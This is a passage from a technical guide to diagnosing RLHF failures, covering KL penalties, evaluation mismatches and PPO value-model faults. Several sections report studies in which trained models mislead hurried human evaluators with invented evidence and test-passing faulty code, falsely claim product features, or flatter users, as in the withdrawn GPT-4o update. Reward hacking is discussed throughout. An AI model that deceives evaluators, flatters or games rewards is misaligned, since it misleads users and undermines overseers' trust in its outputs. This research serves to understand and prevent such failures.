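With $\beta$ = 0.05, Qwen scored 6% higher on similar problems and 19% higher on college science questions with $k_1$ in the reward than with $k_3$ in the loss. Llama scored 16% and 4% higher. Shah and colleagues list the settings that put $k_1$ in the reward for VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL, three popular training libraries.

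These experiments calculated reward by checking answers, so there was no reward model to exploit. They show that a misplaced penalty can damage training, but they don't measure how well each version prevents reward hacking. Tang and Munos found little difference between $k_3$ in the loss and the correct gradient when an 8-billion-parameter model stayed close to its reference. The difference was large when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a very different 70-billion-parameter one. The error probably matters most in long runs, where over-optimisation is also most likely.

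Putting $k_1$ in the reward can fail with GRPO. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried it on three Qwen3 models in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, and training collapsed in all three, probably because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. If all the answers in a group are correct, their rewards differ only by the KL penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels $\beta$, so a tiny $\beta$ has the same effect as a huge one. Shah and colleagues avoided this because their algorithms didn't divide by the standard deviation.

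Yao and colleagues instead standardise the scores first, then subtract the penalty. Each token's penalty covers the log ratios of that token and all later ones, because an early token can commit the policy to an unusual continuation. A penalty in the loss covers only the token itself. On the largest model, their method solved 96% of problems in a standard mathematics test within 16 attempts, compared with 90% for the usual GRPO penalty. On the two smaller models, results were mixed across tests.

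In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) instead recommend penalizing each token only for its own KL term, not those of later tokens, when training reasoning models, whose answers are long and whose rewards are reliable. Neither condition is typical of training on human preferences, so the argument is weaker there. They also give an estimator that has both the right value and the right gradient when used in the loss. It multiplies $k_1$, treated as a constant during differentiation, by a factor that always equals 1 but has the gradient of $\log \pi$.

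### How to check the penalty

The first check is to measure the KL distance between the model and the reference model before training, which takes a few minutes. If the reference model is the starting model, the distance should be zero, apart from rounding. A larger distance may mean that the code loaded the wrong model or formatted the prompts differently for the two models.

During training, the team should record KL distance both per answer and per token. If the average stays at 0.05 nats per token while answers grow from 200 to 400 tokens, the total per answer doubles from 10 to 20 nats. With the $k_1$ estimator, the value for a single answer can be negative, but an average clearly below zero over many answers indicates a bug, such as computing probabilities at a different temperature from the one used for sampling.

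The team can then compare the gain in reward with the penalty the policy should have incurred, which is $\beta$ times the KL distance. If the penalty is larger, the starting model does better on the training objective than the trained policy. In the invented run from earlier sections, the average score rose by 1.8 standard deviations at a distance of 21 nats. With $\beta$ at 0.2 standard deviations per nat, the penalty would be 4.2 standard deviations, more than twice the gain, so either the penalty isn't working or PPO is optimising badly.

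The team can separate these explanations with two short training runs that differ only in $\beta$, say by a factor of 10. The run with the larger $\beta$ should end at a clearly lower KL distance. If the distances are about the same and neither is close to zero, the penalty probably isn't contributing to the gradient.

A stricter test is to set all the reward model's scores to zero and continue training from a late checkpoint, keeping the original reference model. Only the penalty then drives training, so KL distance should fall. Tang and Munos ran a test like this on a small problem with 100 possible answers. KL distance rose with $k_1$ in the loss but fell with $k_3$, though more slowly than with the correct gradient. The test can therefore miss the $k_3$ error, and someone still has to read the code to find it.

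Once the penalty works, the team can test whether $\beta$ was too small by training four policies, each with three times the $\beta$ of the previous one, and having people compare each policy with the starting model. At 1,300 comparisons per policy, this takes 5,200 judgements. The team then plots the policies' win rates against KL distance, along with the win rates of any checkpoints that people have already rated.

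If the new policies fall on the same curve as the old checkpoints, the penalty has the same effect as early stopping, and the team can use whichever policy is nearest the peak. If they lie above the curve, the stronger penalty has improved the answers more than stopping early would. If even the policies closest to the starting model lose to it, a larger $\beta$ won't solve the problem. Some training code adjusts $\beta$ automatically to hold KL distance near a target, so the team doesn't have to find a new value whenever the scale of the scores changes.

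### A penalty that is too strong

A large $\beta$ can prevent training from improving anything. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that with $\beta$ = 1.0 the penalty discouraged all changes to the policy alike, so it would suppress useful changes along with harmful ones. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, scores fell as $\beta$ rose. The signs that $\beta$ is too large are a KL distance near zero, a nearly flat reward curve and a win rate close to 50%.

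Such a penalty can't explain a large loss to the starting model if that model is also the reference. With $\beta$ at 10 standard deviations of the score, the best policy is 0.005 nats from the reference. Its win rate against the reference is then at least 45% by Pinsker's inequality, and would normally be much closer to 50%.

The exception is when the code loads the pretrained model as the reference instead of the supervised one. The penalty then pulls towards the pretrained model, so a strong penalty can undo the supervised fine-tuning, and raising $\beta$ makes the answers worse.

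## Do the human evaluators test things the preference data did not cover?

A KL penalty limits how far a policy can move towards what the reward model favours, but it helps little if the evaluators want something that the original raters never judged. In that case, a reward model could predict the original raters' choices perfectly and still lead to a policy that the evaluators dislike.

The preference data and the evaluation can differ in four ways:

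| What differs | Example in the preference data | Example in the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Single questions in English | Long conversations, some in Spanish |
| Criteria | Which answer do you like more? | Which answer is more accurate? |
| Raters | Crowd workers | Doctors, or the product's users |
| Conditions | Two minutes, no sources | Half an hour and a search engine |

Human evaluations often differ from the preference data in several of these ways at once. For example, a hospital that asks doctors to evaluate a chatbot trained on crowd workers' choices changes the raters, and probably the criteria and prompts too.

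### A weak category that the average hides

Suppose 95% of a team's test pairs are about general topics, where its reward model is 97% accurate. The other 5% are about medicine, where it is 57% accurate. The average is

$$0.95 \times 0.97 + 0.05 \times 0.57 = 0.95$$

If the human evaluation draws 40% of its prompts from medicine, the same reward model's accuracy on that mix is

$$0.60 \times 0.97 + 0.40 \times 0.57 = 0.81$$

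A test set of 400 pairs would contain only 20 medical ones. The margin of error would then be about 22 points, which could be small enough to detect a problem with the medical scores but too large to tell how bad it is.

Reward model errors that follow a pattern, such as favouring confident diagnoses, could make the medical answers worse, though independent noise alone wouldn't. Suppose the reward model does favour confident diagnoses, and the trained policy wins 55% of comparisons on general prompts but 35% on medical ones. Its overall win rate is then 54% on the preference data's mix of prompts and 47% on the evaluation's. The overall rate drops below 50% once medical prompts make up more than a quarter of the total.

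A reward model's accuracy in a category doesn't always predict the policy's results in that category. Wen, Lou and colleagues compared ten reward models in simulation and split their results by type of prompt. With best-of-n, results on mathematics correlated at 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics and at most 0.34 with accuracy on any other category. With PPO, accuracy on mathematics was the worst predictor of results on mathematics, with a correlation of 0.15. The researchers suspect that different types of prompt influence each other during PPO. A team should therefore split both the reward model's accuracy and the policy's win rate by category.

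### Counselling conversations

In *PRMB*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 reward models on counselling that continues over six sessions, a kind of prompt that general preference data rarely include. They built 13,893 prompts from 118 cases of cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking therapy. Each test pair contains the counsellor's own reply, which is the better one, and a worse reply from a language model told to include a subtle fault that therapy clients have complained about, such as not listening.

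The reward models chose the counsellor's reply in 65% to 86% of pairs. Three licensed practitioners, who each judged the same 200 pairs, chose it in 86%, 92% and 94%. Six leading reward models averaged more than 76% accuracy when the counsellor was assigning homework or summarising, but only about 65% when the counsellor was setting the session's agenda.

In a harder test, reward models had to rank the counsellor's reply above four faulty ones, and success rates fell to between 40% and 73%. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that pairwise tests overestimate reward models. But some fall is inevitable when a model must get four comparisons right instead of one. If the comparisons were independent, a reward model that is right on 86% of pairs would get all four right only 56% of the time. The reward model with that accuracy did so 67% of the time.

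Zhou and colleagues also checked whether their ranking of reward models predicts results. The reward models picked the best of 16 replies from each of four language models, and an automatic measure called BERTScore compared the chosen replies with the counsellor's. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with these results, against 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The reported p-values imply that only nine reward models took part, so this difference means very little. Both the benchmark and the outcome measure define success by the counsellor's reply, and no people rated the chosen replies.

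### Personal preferences

Evaluators may also want different things. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,830 questions from individual users, each with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that followed the list and one that avoided it. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for general quality, but when they scored the answers against the user's list, those that followed it averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the others about 1.5.

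The most accurate reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose the right answer in 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the topic. When it also saw the user's profile and list, it scored 98% to 99%, so it could apply a user's wishes once it knew them, but couldn't guess them from the question. Even the 72% to 76% may overstate its ability to do so, because raters also gave the preferred answers slightly higher marks for general quality. Adding the user's past questions made reward models less accurate, unless another model first turned those questions into a list of likely wishes.

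Ma and colleagues then used six reward models to train a policy with half a billion parameters. A larger language model scored its responses from 0 to 1 against each user's list. The correlation between benchmark accuracy and these scores was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. With only six reward models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the study can't show that benchmark accuracy predicts the scores.

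The individual results are more informative. Best-of-16 improved on the starting model with all six reward models, but PPO made the average score worse with two of them. A third PPO policy averaged 0.14, the same as the starting model, but its scores by topic were very different:

| Topic | Starting model | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Arts and entertainment | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Lifestyle | 0.15 | 0.36 |
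| Society and culture | 0.14 | 0.02 |

An evaluation would have shown a large improvement if most of its questions had been about lifestyle, and a large decline if most had been about the arts. Ma and colleagues used no KL penalty, so over-optimisation may have caused the declines.

### Wrong answers that convince people in a hurry

If raters have little time, training can favour answers that look right over answers that are right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by training two 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. One model answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its choices, and the other wrote programs. The story task used two different reward models, while the programming reward depended on whether the code passed the two easiest tests.

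People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For the programs, ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes and could run the code. Approval rose in all three setups while correctness barely changed, and people accepted more of the wrong answers:

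| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. A team that used similar evaluators would have concluded that training had worked, and would have seen the problem only by giving the evaluators more time or an answer key.

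Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and disputed these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training on questions about stories, the reward model never saw the stories themselves. The policy saw only the beginning of each story, which in 86% to 88% of cases contained too little information to answer the question. The reward model therefore couldn't reward the policy for being correct, and the policy couldn't learn to be.

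When Chandna and colleagues provided the full story for both, used a newer base model and added step-by-step reasoning, PPO raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They reran only the general reward model on the stories and didn't repeat the human study. They found milder problems in the programming task, where, for example, about a third of the prompts were cut off.

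Wen, Zhong and colleagues reply in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that popular training software often truncates text. They also say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because real raters can't check a long source in limited time. Their results are therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, but a good example of mismatched conditions, since the evaluators had a source that the reward model lacked. A team can quickly check for this mismatch by printing the reward model's exact input and comparing it with what the evaluators see.

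### Ratings given before the outcome is known

Advice can also seem good until someone acts on it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers who could see prices but not features. A language model played the shoppers and chose the better of two conversations. As PPO training continued, satisfaction rose, but the purchases got worse. The chatbots had learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

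In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the same research group measured how often one of these models claimed that the cheapest product had the feature a shopper wanted. When the model had no information about the feature, such claims rose from 20.9% before RLHF to 84.5% after. When the model knew that the product lacked the feature, they rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The group argues that the model had mainly stopped reporting the truth, rather than become much more confused about it.

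A rater who judges the conversation straight away has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. Liang and colleagues therefore simulated the purchase and showed raters the result before asking for a preference. With this change, both satisfaction and purchase value rose during training. Most of the evidence comes from simulated shoppers, but a study with real participants also favoured the new method.

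### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

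Adding two reward signals together can reverse which answer training favours, even when testing each signal separately shows no reversal. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 0.5 points higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.3 points higher. With either signal alone, the candid answer still leads by 0.2 points, and training at $\beta$ = 0.1 multiplies its odds against the flattering answer by $e^2$, or about 7. With both signals, the flattering answer leads by 0.1 points, and training multiplies its odds against the candid answer by $e$, or about 2.7.

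Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, offline tests generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, and it launched the model because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would block future releases over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. In its first statement, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback".

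The episode involves at least two mismatches. Users gave the thumbs-up ratings while experts did the testing, and a thumbs-up measures immediate approval, whereas the later criticism concerned users' wellbeing. The episode is weaker evidence that experts judge better than users, because the testers had mostly worried about tone and style, and none had explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI also doesn't say how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

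### Whose judgement should count?

The original raters might prefer a warm answer that exaggerates a drug's benefits, while the evaluators prefer a dry but accurate one. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that how the team should handle such a disagreement depends on why it asked people for their judgments. Raters may be standing in for the designers, who can then overrule them freely. They may be providing evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may represent the public, which gives them some authority to decide how the model should behave.

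The case for trusting the evaluators over the preference labelers is strongest on questions of fact. A pharmacist with a reference book is more likely to be right about a drug than a crowd worker with two minutes. The case also applies to safety, where a person choosing between two answers may not be able to see the harm.

The raters have a better case on matters of taste, such as warmth or humour, where expertise is less decisive. They may also far outnumber the in-house experts and be more like the product's users. A few experts who overrule them could be imposing their own preferences. But Coyne thinks raters have authority only if they are a random or representative group and the designers have agreed to accept their decisions. Crowd workers hired for speed or price don't meet the first condition.

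Coyne recommends having different people judge different qualities. Pharmacists could judge the drug answer's accuracy and users its warmth. Because each group judges only one quality, neither can settle how much accuracy a team should give up for warmth. The developer has to choose, and setting an explicit weight at least lets others see and challenge that choice. One setting may not suit everybody. OpenAI pointed out that 500 million people a week used ChatGPT, and that no single default could match all their preferences.

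Some disagreements may not reflect real preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content in the PRISM dataset received ratings across the whole scale, and suggests that people often have no real preference about greetings or routine facts. Asking the same people again a few days later would show which judgements are stable.

### How to find the mismatch

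The easiest check is to compare the prompts in the preference data with those in the human evaluation. A language model can sort both sets by topic, language and number of turns, and a person can check a sample of the results. The team then multiplies the reward model's accuracy in each category by that category's share of the evaluation prompts, and adds up the results. If the total is still near 95%, the different mix of categories probably isn't why the language model did worse.

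Next, the team splits the evaluation's win rate by category. With 1,300 comparisons, the standard error is about 2 points for a category that makes up 40% of them and about 6 points for one that makes up 5%. Among 20 categories, about one will look significantly different from 50% by chance, so the team should confirm any weak category on fresh prompts.

To compare the raters, both groups label the same pairs of answers, with at least two people from each group per pair. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the rates of agreement within each group, and $C$ the rate of agreement between one person from each. If all pairs are equally hard and individual errors are independent, the majority views of the two groups match on a share

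$$m = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{2C - 1}{\sqrt{(2A_1 - 1)(2A_2 - 1)}}\right)$$

of pairs. Suppose people agree 75% of the time within the first group and 80% within the second. If the groups had the same majority views, people from different groups would agree about 77% of the time. If they agree only 60% of the time, $m$ is 68%, so the groups really do want different things on about a third of the pairs.

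To find out why the original raters and the evaluators choose differently, the team can give some of the raters the evaluators' instructions, others the same time and sources as the evaluators, and a third group both. If one of these changes brings the raters' choices close to the evaluators', it is probably the cause. If even both together do not, the difference is probably in the people themselves.

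Evaluators' reasons can suggest what to look for, but they aren't reliable evidence of why evaluators chose an answer. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between chatbot answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. They failed to notice 91% of the time, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. Wu suggests having people state their criteria before they choose. A team can also test a stated reason. If evaluators say they dislike an answer's flattery, the team can remove only the flattery and see whether new evaluators prefer the edited version.

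### Closing the gap

When the evaluation's prompts differ from those in the preference data, the best remedy is usually to collect comparisons in the weak category. In the medical example, raising accuracy on medical prompts from 57% to 80% would raise accuracy on the evaluation's mix from 81% to 90%. Raising accuracy on general prompts from 97% to 99% would raise it only to 82%.

If the criteria differ, the team can train a separate reward model for each one. They can then see in the training logs whether accuracy falls while warmth rises, which a single combined score would hide. When the team combines the scores for training, the weights should account for differences in spread. If warmth scores have five times the standard deviation of accuracy scores, equal weights give warmth about five times the influence. For a criterion such as medical accuracy, the team may prefer to set a minimum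 standard, so that no amount of warmth can make up for a dangerous error. The policy can still hack each reward model, so people need to check the trained policy on every criterion.

Where raters lacked time, sources or clear priorities, the team should change the task before collecting more labels. It can revise the instructions to state which quality comes first when two conflict, and show raters the relevant source or, as in *RLHS*, the likely outcome of following the advice. To check how much of the old data no longer fits, the team can have one group of raters relabel a sample under the new instructions and another group relabel the same sample under the old ones. The second group is necessary because many labels would change even under the old instructions. If 25% change under the old instructions and 40% under the new ones, the new instructions have shifted people's choices, and the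 team should relabel the affected kinds of pair before retraining the reward model.

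## Is PPO itself failing, through its value estimates or noisy updates?

A fault in PPO can damage the policy even if the reward model scores every answer correctly. Such faults often make the proxy reward stall or fall, whereas reward hacking raises it. But PPO can also reach a high proxy reward while making other changes that people dislike, so a rising reward curve doesn't rule out a PPO fault.

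### One PPO update

Each update has five steps:

1. The policy writes a batch of answers, and the code records the probability of every sampled token.
2. The code combines the reward model's scores and the KL charges into a reward $r_t$ for every token $t$. Only the last token's reward includes the answer's score.
3. The value model predicts $V_t$, the total reward still to come just before token $t$.
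4. The code computes each token's advantage, an estimate of how much better the answer went after that token than the value model had predicted.
5. A few gradient steps raise the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lower the probability of the others. The value model trains on the same batch.

Step 4 uses generalised advantage estimation, which Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, derive in detail. It starts with how much each token changed the expected total:

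$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

After the last token, $V$ is zero. The advantage adds up these changes, with less weight on later ones:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The setting $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and 0.95 is common. With $\lambda$ = 1, the predictions in between cancel, which leaves the reward that actually followed minus $V_t$. (The general formula also has a discount for later rewards, which RLHF code usually switches off.)

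In step 5, let $\rho_t$ be the token's new probability divided by its probability before the update. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where clip limits the ratio to the given range. With $\epsilon$ = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage and a probability of 30% adds nothing more to the objective once it passes 36%. Clipping therefore limits the effect of a wrong advantage within one batch. The next batch starts from the new probabilities, so errors in the same direction can add up.

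### Three tokens and a wrong prediction

Suppose an answer has three tokens and scores 1, the KL charge is zero, and every other answer the policy might have given would also score 1. No token made any difference, so all three advantages should be zero. With $\lambda$ = 0.95, they depend on the value model as follows:

| Predictions before tokens 1, 2 and 3 | Advantage of token 1 | Advantage of token 2 | Advantage of token 3 |
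|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0.5, 1 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0.5 | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

A single low prediction gives undeserved credit to the token that follows it. It also penalizes the token before it, but the later correction cancels almost all of that penalty. With $\lambda$ = 0, the earlier token would get the full −0.5. In the last row, the predictions rise through the answer, so every token gets undeserved credit, and the first gets the most.

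With $\lambda$ = 1, wrong value predictions add noise to the gradient but no bias. The error in $V_t$ depends only on the text before token $t$, so it is the same whichever token the policy picks, and its effect on the gradient averages out. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) uses $\lambda$ = 1 in its main experiments for this reason. With a smaller $\lambda$, the advantage also includes errors in later predictions. These depend on the chosen token, so they can push the policy in the wrong direction.

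### Value models copied from reward models

Teams often start the value model as a copy of the reward model, because both turn text into a number. Yuan, Yue and colleagues found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) that this can ruin training. A reward model learns to score finished answers, so it tends to give unfinished ones low scores. A value model should instead predict how the finished answer will score. The copy's predictions therefore start too low and rise through the answer, as in the last row of the table. This rise inflates the advantages of early tokens.

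In their PPO runs, answers became much shorter as soon as training began, and accuracy fell. Value predictions that are too low early in an answer can have this effect. Suppose, for example, that every answer scores 1, but the value model's predictions rise evenly from 0 to 1 over 1,000 tokens. If the policy ends its answer after 100 tokens, the end token's advantage is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If it writes another token instead, the advantage is only about 0.02, because $\lambda$ = 0.95 shrinks later increases in predicted value almost to nothing. Training then strongly favours stopping, even though the longer answer would have scored just as well.

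Yuan and colleagues fixed this by training the value model alone, on answers from the unchanged starting policy, before PPO began. They also set $\lambda$ to 1 in the value model's training targets while keeping 0.95 for the policy. With 0.95 in the targets, only 0.6% of the final reward reaches a token 100 places earlier, so the value model learns mostly from its own predictions. They tested a 32-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition:

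| Method | Problems solved on the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6% |
| PPO with pretrained value model | 29.4% |
| PPO with pretrained value model and separate settings of lambda | 41.9% |
| GRPO, with no value model | 35.8% |

After pretraining, answers no longer collapsed in length. But these were long mathematical answers, a program checked whether they were correct, and the runs had no KL penalty. The experiment doesn't show how often the same fault makes people like a chatbot less.

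An earlier experiment with chatbots found a much smaller effect. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO, starting the value model from either the reward model or the supervised model. Both versions converged to similar results and differed mainly in how stable they were early in training. Pretraining the value model made training more stable, and the researchers recommended it.

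The two findings may be compatible. Chatbot answers are usually much shorter than long mathematical reasoning, so the reward has to be passed back through fewer tokens. Zheng and colleagues also used a KL penalty and normalised their rewards. When their basic version of PPO collapsed, the answers got longer. If a model's answers shrink in the first few updates, the value model may be the cause. If they keep growing, a length bias in the reward model is more likely.

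Newer work also supports training the value model first. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to operate phones, with rewards between 0 and 1. A randomly initialised value model destroyed the policy immediately. Either a warm-up phase or starting every prediction at 0.1 prevented this. *S3AC* (2026) reports that pretraining the value model on answers from several policies made it more accurate early in training than pretraining on answers from one, though the two datasets also differed in size.

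### Value models that add noise

The usual measure of a value model is explained variance:

$$EV = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(R - V)}{\text{Var}(R)}$$

Here $R$ is the reward that actually followed. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the value model does no better than a constant. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, show why zero is the dividing line. Let $S$ be the variance of the true expected reward across different points in the answers, $E$ the variance of the value model's error, and $N$ the randomness that remains in the outcome. If the error is independent of that randomness, then

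$$EV = \frac{S - E}{S + N}$$

When explained variance is negative, the value model's errors vary more than the returns it predicts, so subtracting its predictions makes the advantages noisier than subtracting the average return would. Even a perfect value model can only reach an explained variance of $S/(S+N)$, where $S$ is the predictable variance in returns and $N$ is the unpredictable variance. A low positive explained variance may therefore just mean that returns are hard to predict.

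Pan and colleagues tested this on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. For about the first 150 steps of PPO, explained variance was low, gradients were large and the policy improved unsteadily. Learning was faster when they trained the value model before the policy, and also when they used the batch average in place of its predictions during the early steps. On FrozenLake, another grid game, they added random noise to the predictions of a fully trained value model. Performance got steadily worse as they added more noise, which is good evidence that bad predictions cause the damage.

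A value model can have a decent explained variance and still miss changes in expected reward within an answer. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured the true expected reward at each point by having the policy finish half-written answers many times. That reward often jumped between one step of reasoning and the next, but the value model's predictions stayed nearly flat. During training, the value model got better at telling good answers from bad ones but worse at locating where an answer had gone wrong.

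One reason is that ordinary training gives every token in an answer the same target, the final reward $R$. For an answer with $T$ tokens and an average prediction $\bar V$, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (V_t - R)^2 = (\bar V - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (V_t - \bar V)^2$$

The second part penalises any variation within the answer. With unlimited data and a flexible enough value model, the true expected rewards would still minimise the average loss, so the penalty matters most when the value model is undertrained. Li and colleagues trained the value model on only three well-separated tokens per answer. Its squared error fell by 36% at 30% of the way through the answers, and by 11% and 21% at later points. The policies also solved more problems, though these were again reasoning tasks with checkable answers.

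### Reward models that barely separate the policy's answers

PPO can also make little progress because the reward model gives the policy's answers to a prompt nearly equal scores. The variance of these scores, called reward variance, equals half the average squared difference between two random answers' scores. It can be very low even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. For example, a reward model might separate strong and weak models' answers by 3 points in the accuracy test, but give the policy's own answers scores of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02.

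Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as

$$(\text{average reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer. The proof shows that when scores are nearly equal, both the gradient and its rate of change are small, so the policy can't move quickly. It assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

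They tested the idea by training a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, a method that has no value model. A gold reward model stood in for human judgement. They made a second version of it that ranked answers identically but gave them more similar scores. Although this version was perfectly accurate, training with it raised gold reward much more slowly than training with several reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. During the first two or so passes over the prompts, one of those less accurate models even worked better than the gold reward model.

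Across the six non-gold reward models, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in gold reward after one pass, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. These correlations come from only six models, one of which the researchers built specifically to have low variance. In longer runs, the less accurate reward models also led to reward hacking.

Low reward variance is a better explanation for stalled training than for a decline in quality. The theorem holds for any bounded reward function, including the negative of the true reward, so it limits how fast the true reward can fall as well as how fast it can rise. Low reward variance should therefore produce a small KL distance and a win rate near 50%. If people clearly dislike the policy, something other than low reward variance must have changed it.

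To check, a team can sample 16 answers to each of a few hundred training prompts and compare the spread of scores within each prompt with the typical score gap between the two answers in a test pair. Training the reward model on comparisons of the policy's own answers may help. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, which put all scores on the same scale, a reward model trained only on such comparisons had a score variance of 0.63, compared with 0.31 for one trained on none.

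### Normalisation

Many PPO programs rescale rewards by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation, then clipping extreme values to a fixed limit. In the experiments of Zheng and colleagues, dividing by the standard deviation alone did little, but the full procedure made training more stable. However, a tight limit can give a good answer and an excellent one the same reward. If scores follow a normal distribution and the limit is 0.3 standard deviations from the average, 76% of answers get either the highest or the lowest possible reward.

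The running standard deviation can also change the strength of the KL penalty during training. If the standard deviation halves because the policy's answers have become more alike, the penalty becomes half as strong relative to the reward.

PPO programs usually normalise advantages as well. If the three-token example were a whole batch, normalisation would change the advantages in its last row from 0.77, 0.50 and 0.10 to 1.1, 0.1 and −1.3, and training would make the last token less likely although there was nothing wrong with it. Normalisation also makes updates about the same size in every batch, even when the differences in score are tiny and most of the advantage is value model error. Low reward variance could then contribute to a decline, because the policy would learn from amplified noise.

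### Truncated answers and reused batches

An answer that reaches the length limit has no end token, so the reward model has to score unfinished text, which was rare in its training data. Many teams give such answers a fixed reward instead, but the value has to suit the scale of the scores. If ordinary answers average −2, a reward of 0 for truncated ones would train the policy to keep writing until it is cut off.

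Some programs assume a truncated answer would have continued and use the value model's prediction for the missing part. Beechey and colleagues compared this with counting the missing part as zero, on phone tasks interrupted by system failures, and found that using zero led to faster learning and more successes. Zero was the lowest possible reward in their tasks, so the equivalent for a reward model with negative scores is a low score rather than zero. A team should track what share of answers reach the length limit and how those answers score.

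Another possible fault is taking too many gradient steps on one batch. If a program splits 512 answers into groups of 64 and goes through them four times, it makes 32 updates before collecting new answers. By the end, the policy may differ noticeably from the one that generated the batch. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability further, but it doesn't reverse a change that is already too large.

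Evidence that reusing batches ruins runs is fairly weak. Zheng and colleagues tested an extreme version, measuring each probability ratio against the reference model throughout training, as if the batch never changed. This caused fluctuations only late in training, and they had expected worse. Beechey and colleagues also found that the policy learned about as well when more of each batch came from its older versions. A team can still test for the problem easily by going through each batch only once.

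### Different probabilities from the same weights

Most training systems use one program to write answers quickly and another to compute gradients. Both load the same weights but do the arithmetic differently, so their token probabilities differ slightly, and occasionally enormously. Yao, Liu and colleagues found tokens that had a probability of 1 in one program and 0 in the other.

*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measures the harm from this mismatch by building a sampling program whose probabilities match the training program's exactly. On mathematics problems, a 30-billion-parameter model with ordinary sampling improved until step 280, then its training reward fell from 0.57 to 0.26. With the matching program, it kept improving, to 0.75. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO fell from 0.87 to about 0.40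 within 650 steps with ordinary sampling, and later to almost zero, but stayed near 0.93 with the matching program.

GRPO clips its updates as PPO does, but this didn't prevent the smaller model's collapse. Training programs usually recompute the old probabilities with the training software instead of using the ones from sampling, so the ratio of new to old probabilities starts at exactly 1 and hides any difference between the two sets. KL estimates based on those ratios looked normal for about 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

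The risk depends on the type of model. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports only small differences in an ordinary dense model, consistent with rounding. Differences were occasionally very large in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network. A rounding error can change which parts a token uses. But the 1.7-billion-parameter model that collapsed was dense, so small differences may also matter if training is long enough. RLHF runs are often shorter. For example, InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts would make only about 240 batches of 128.

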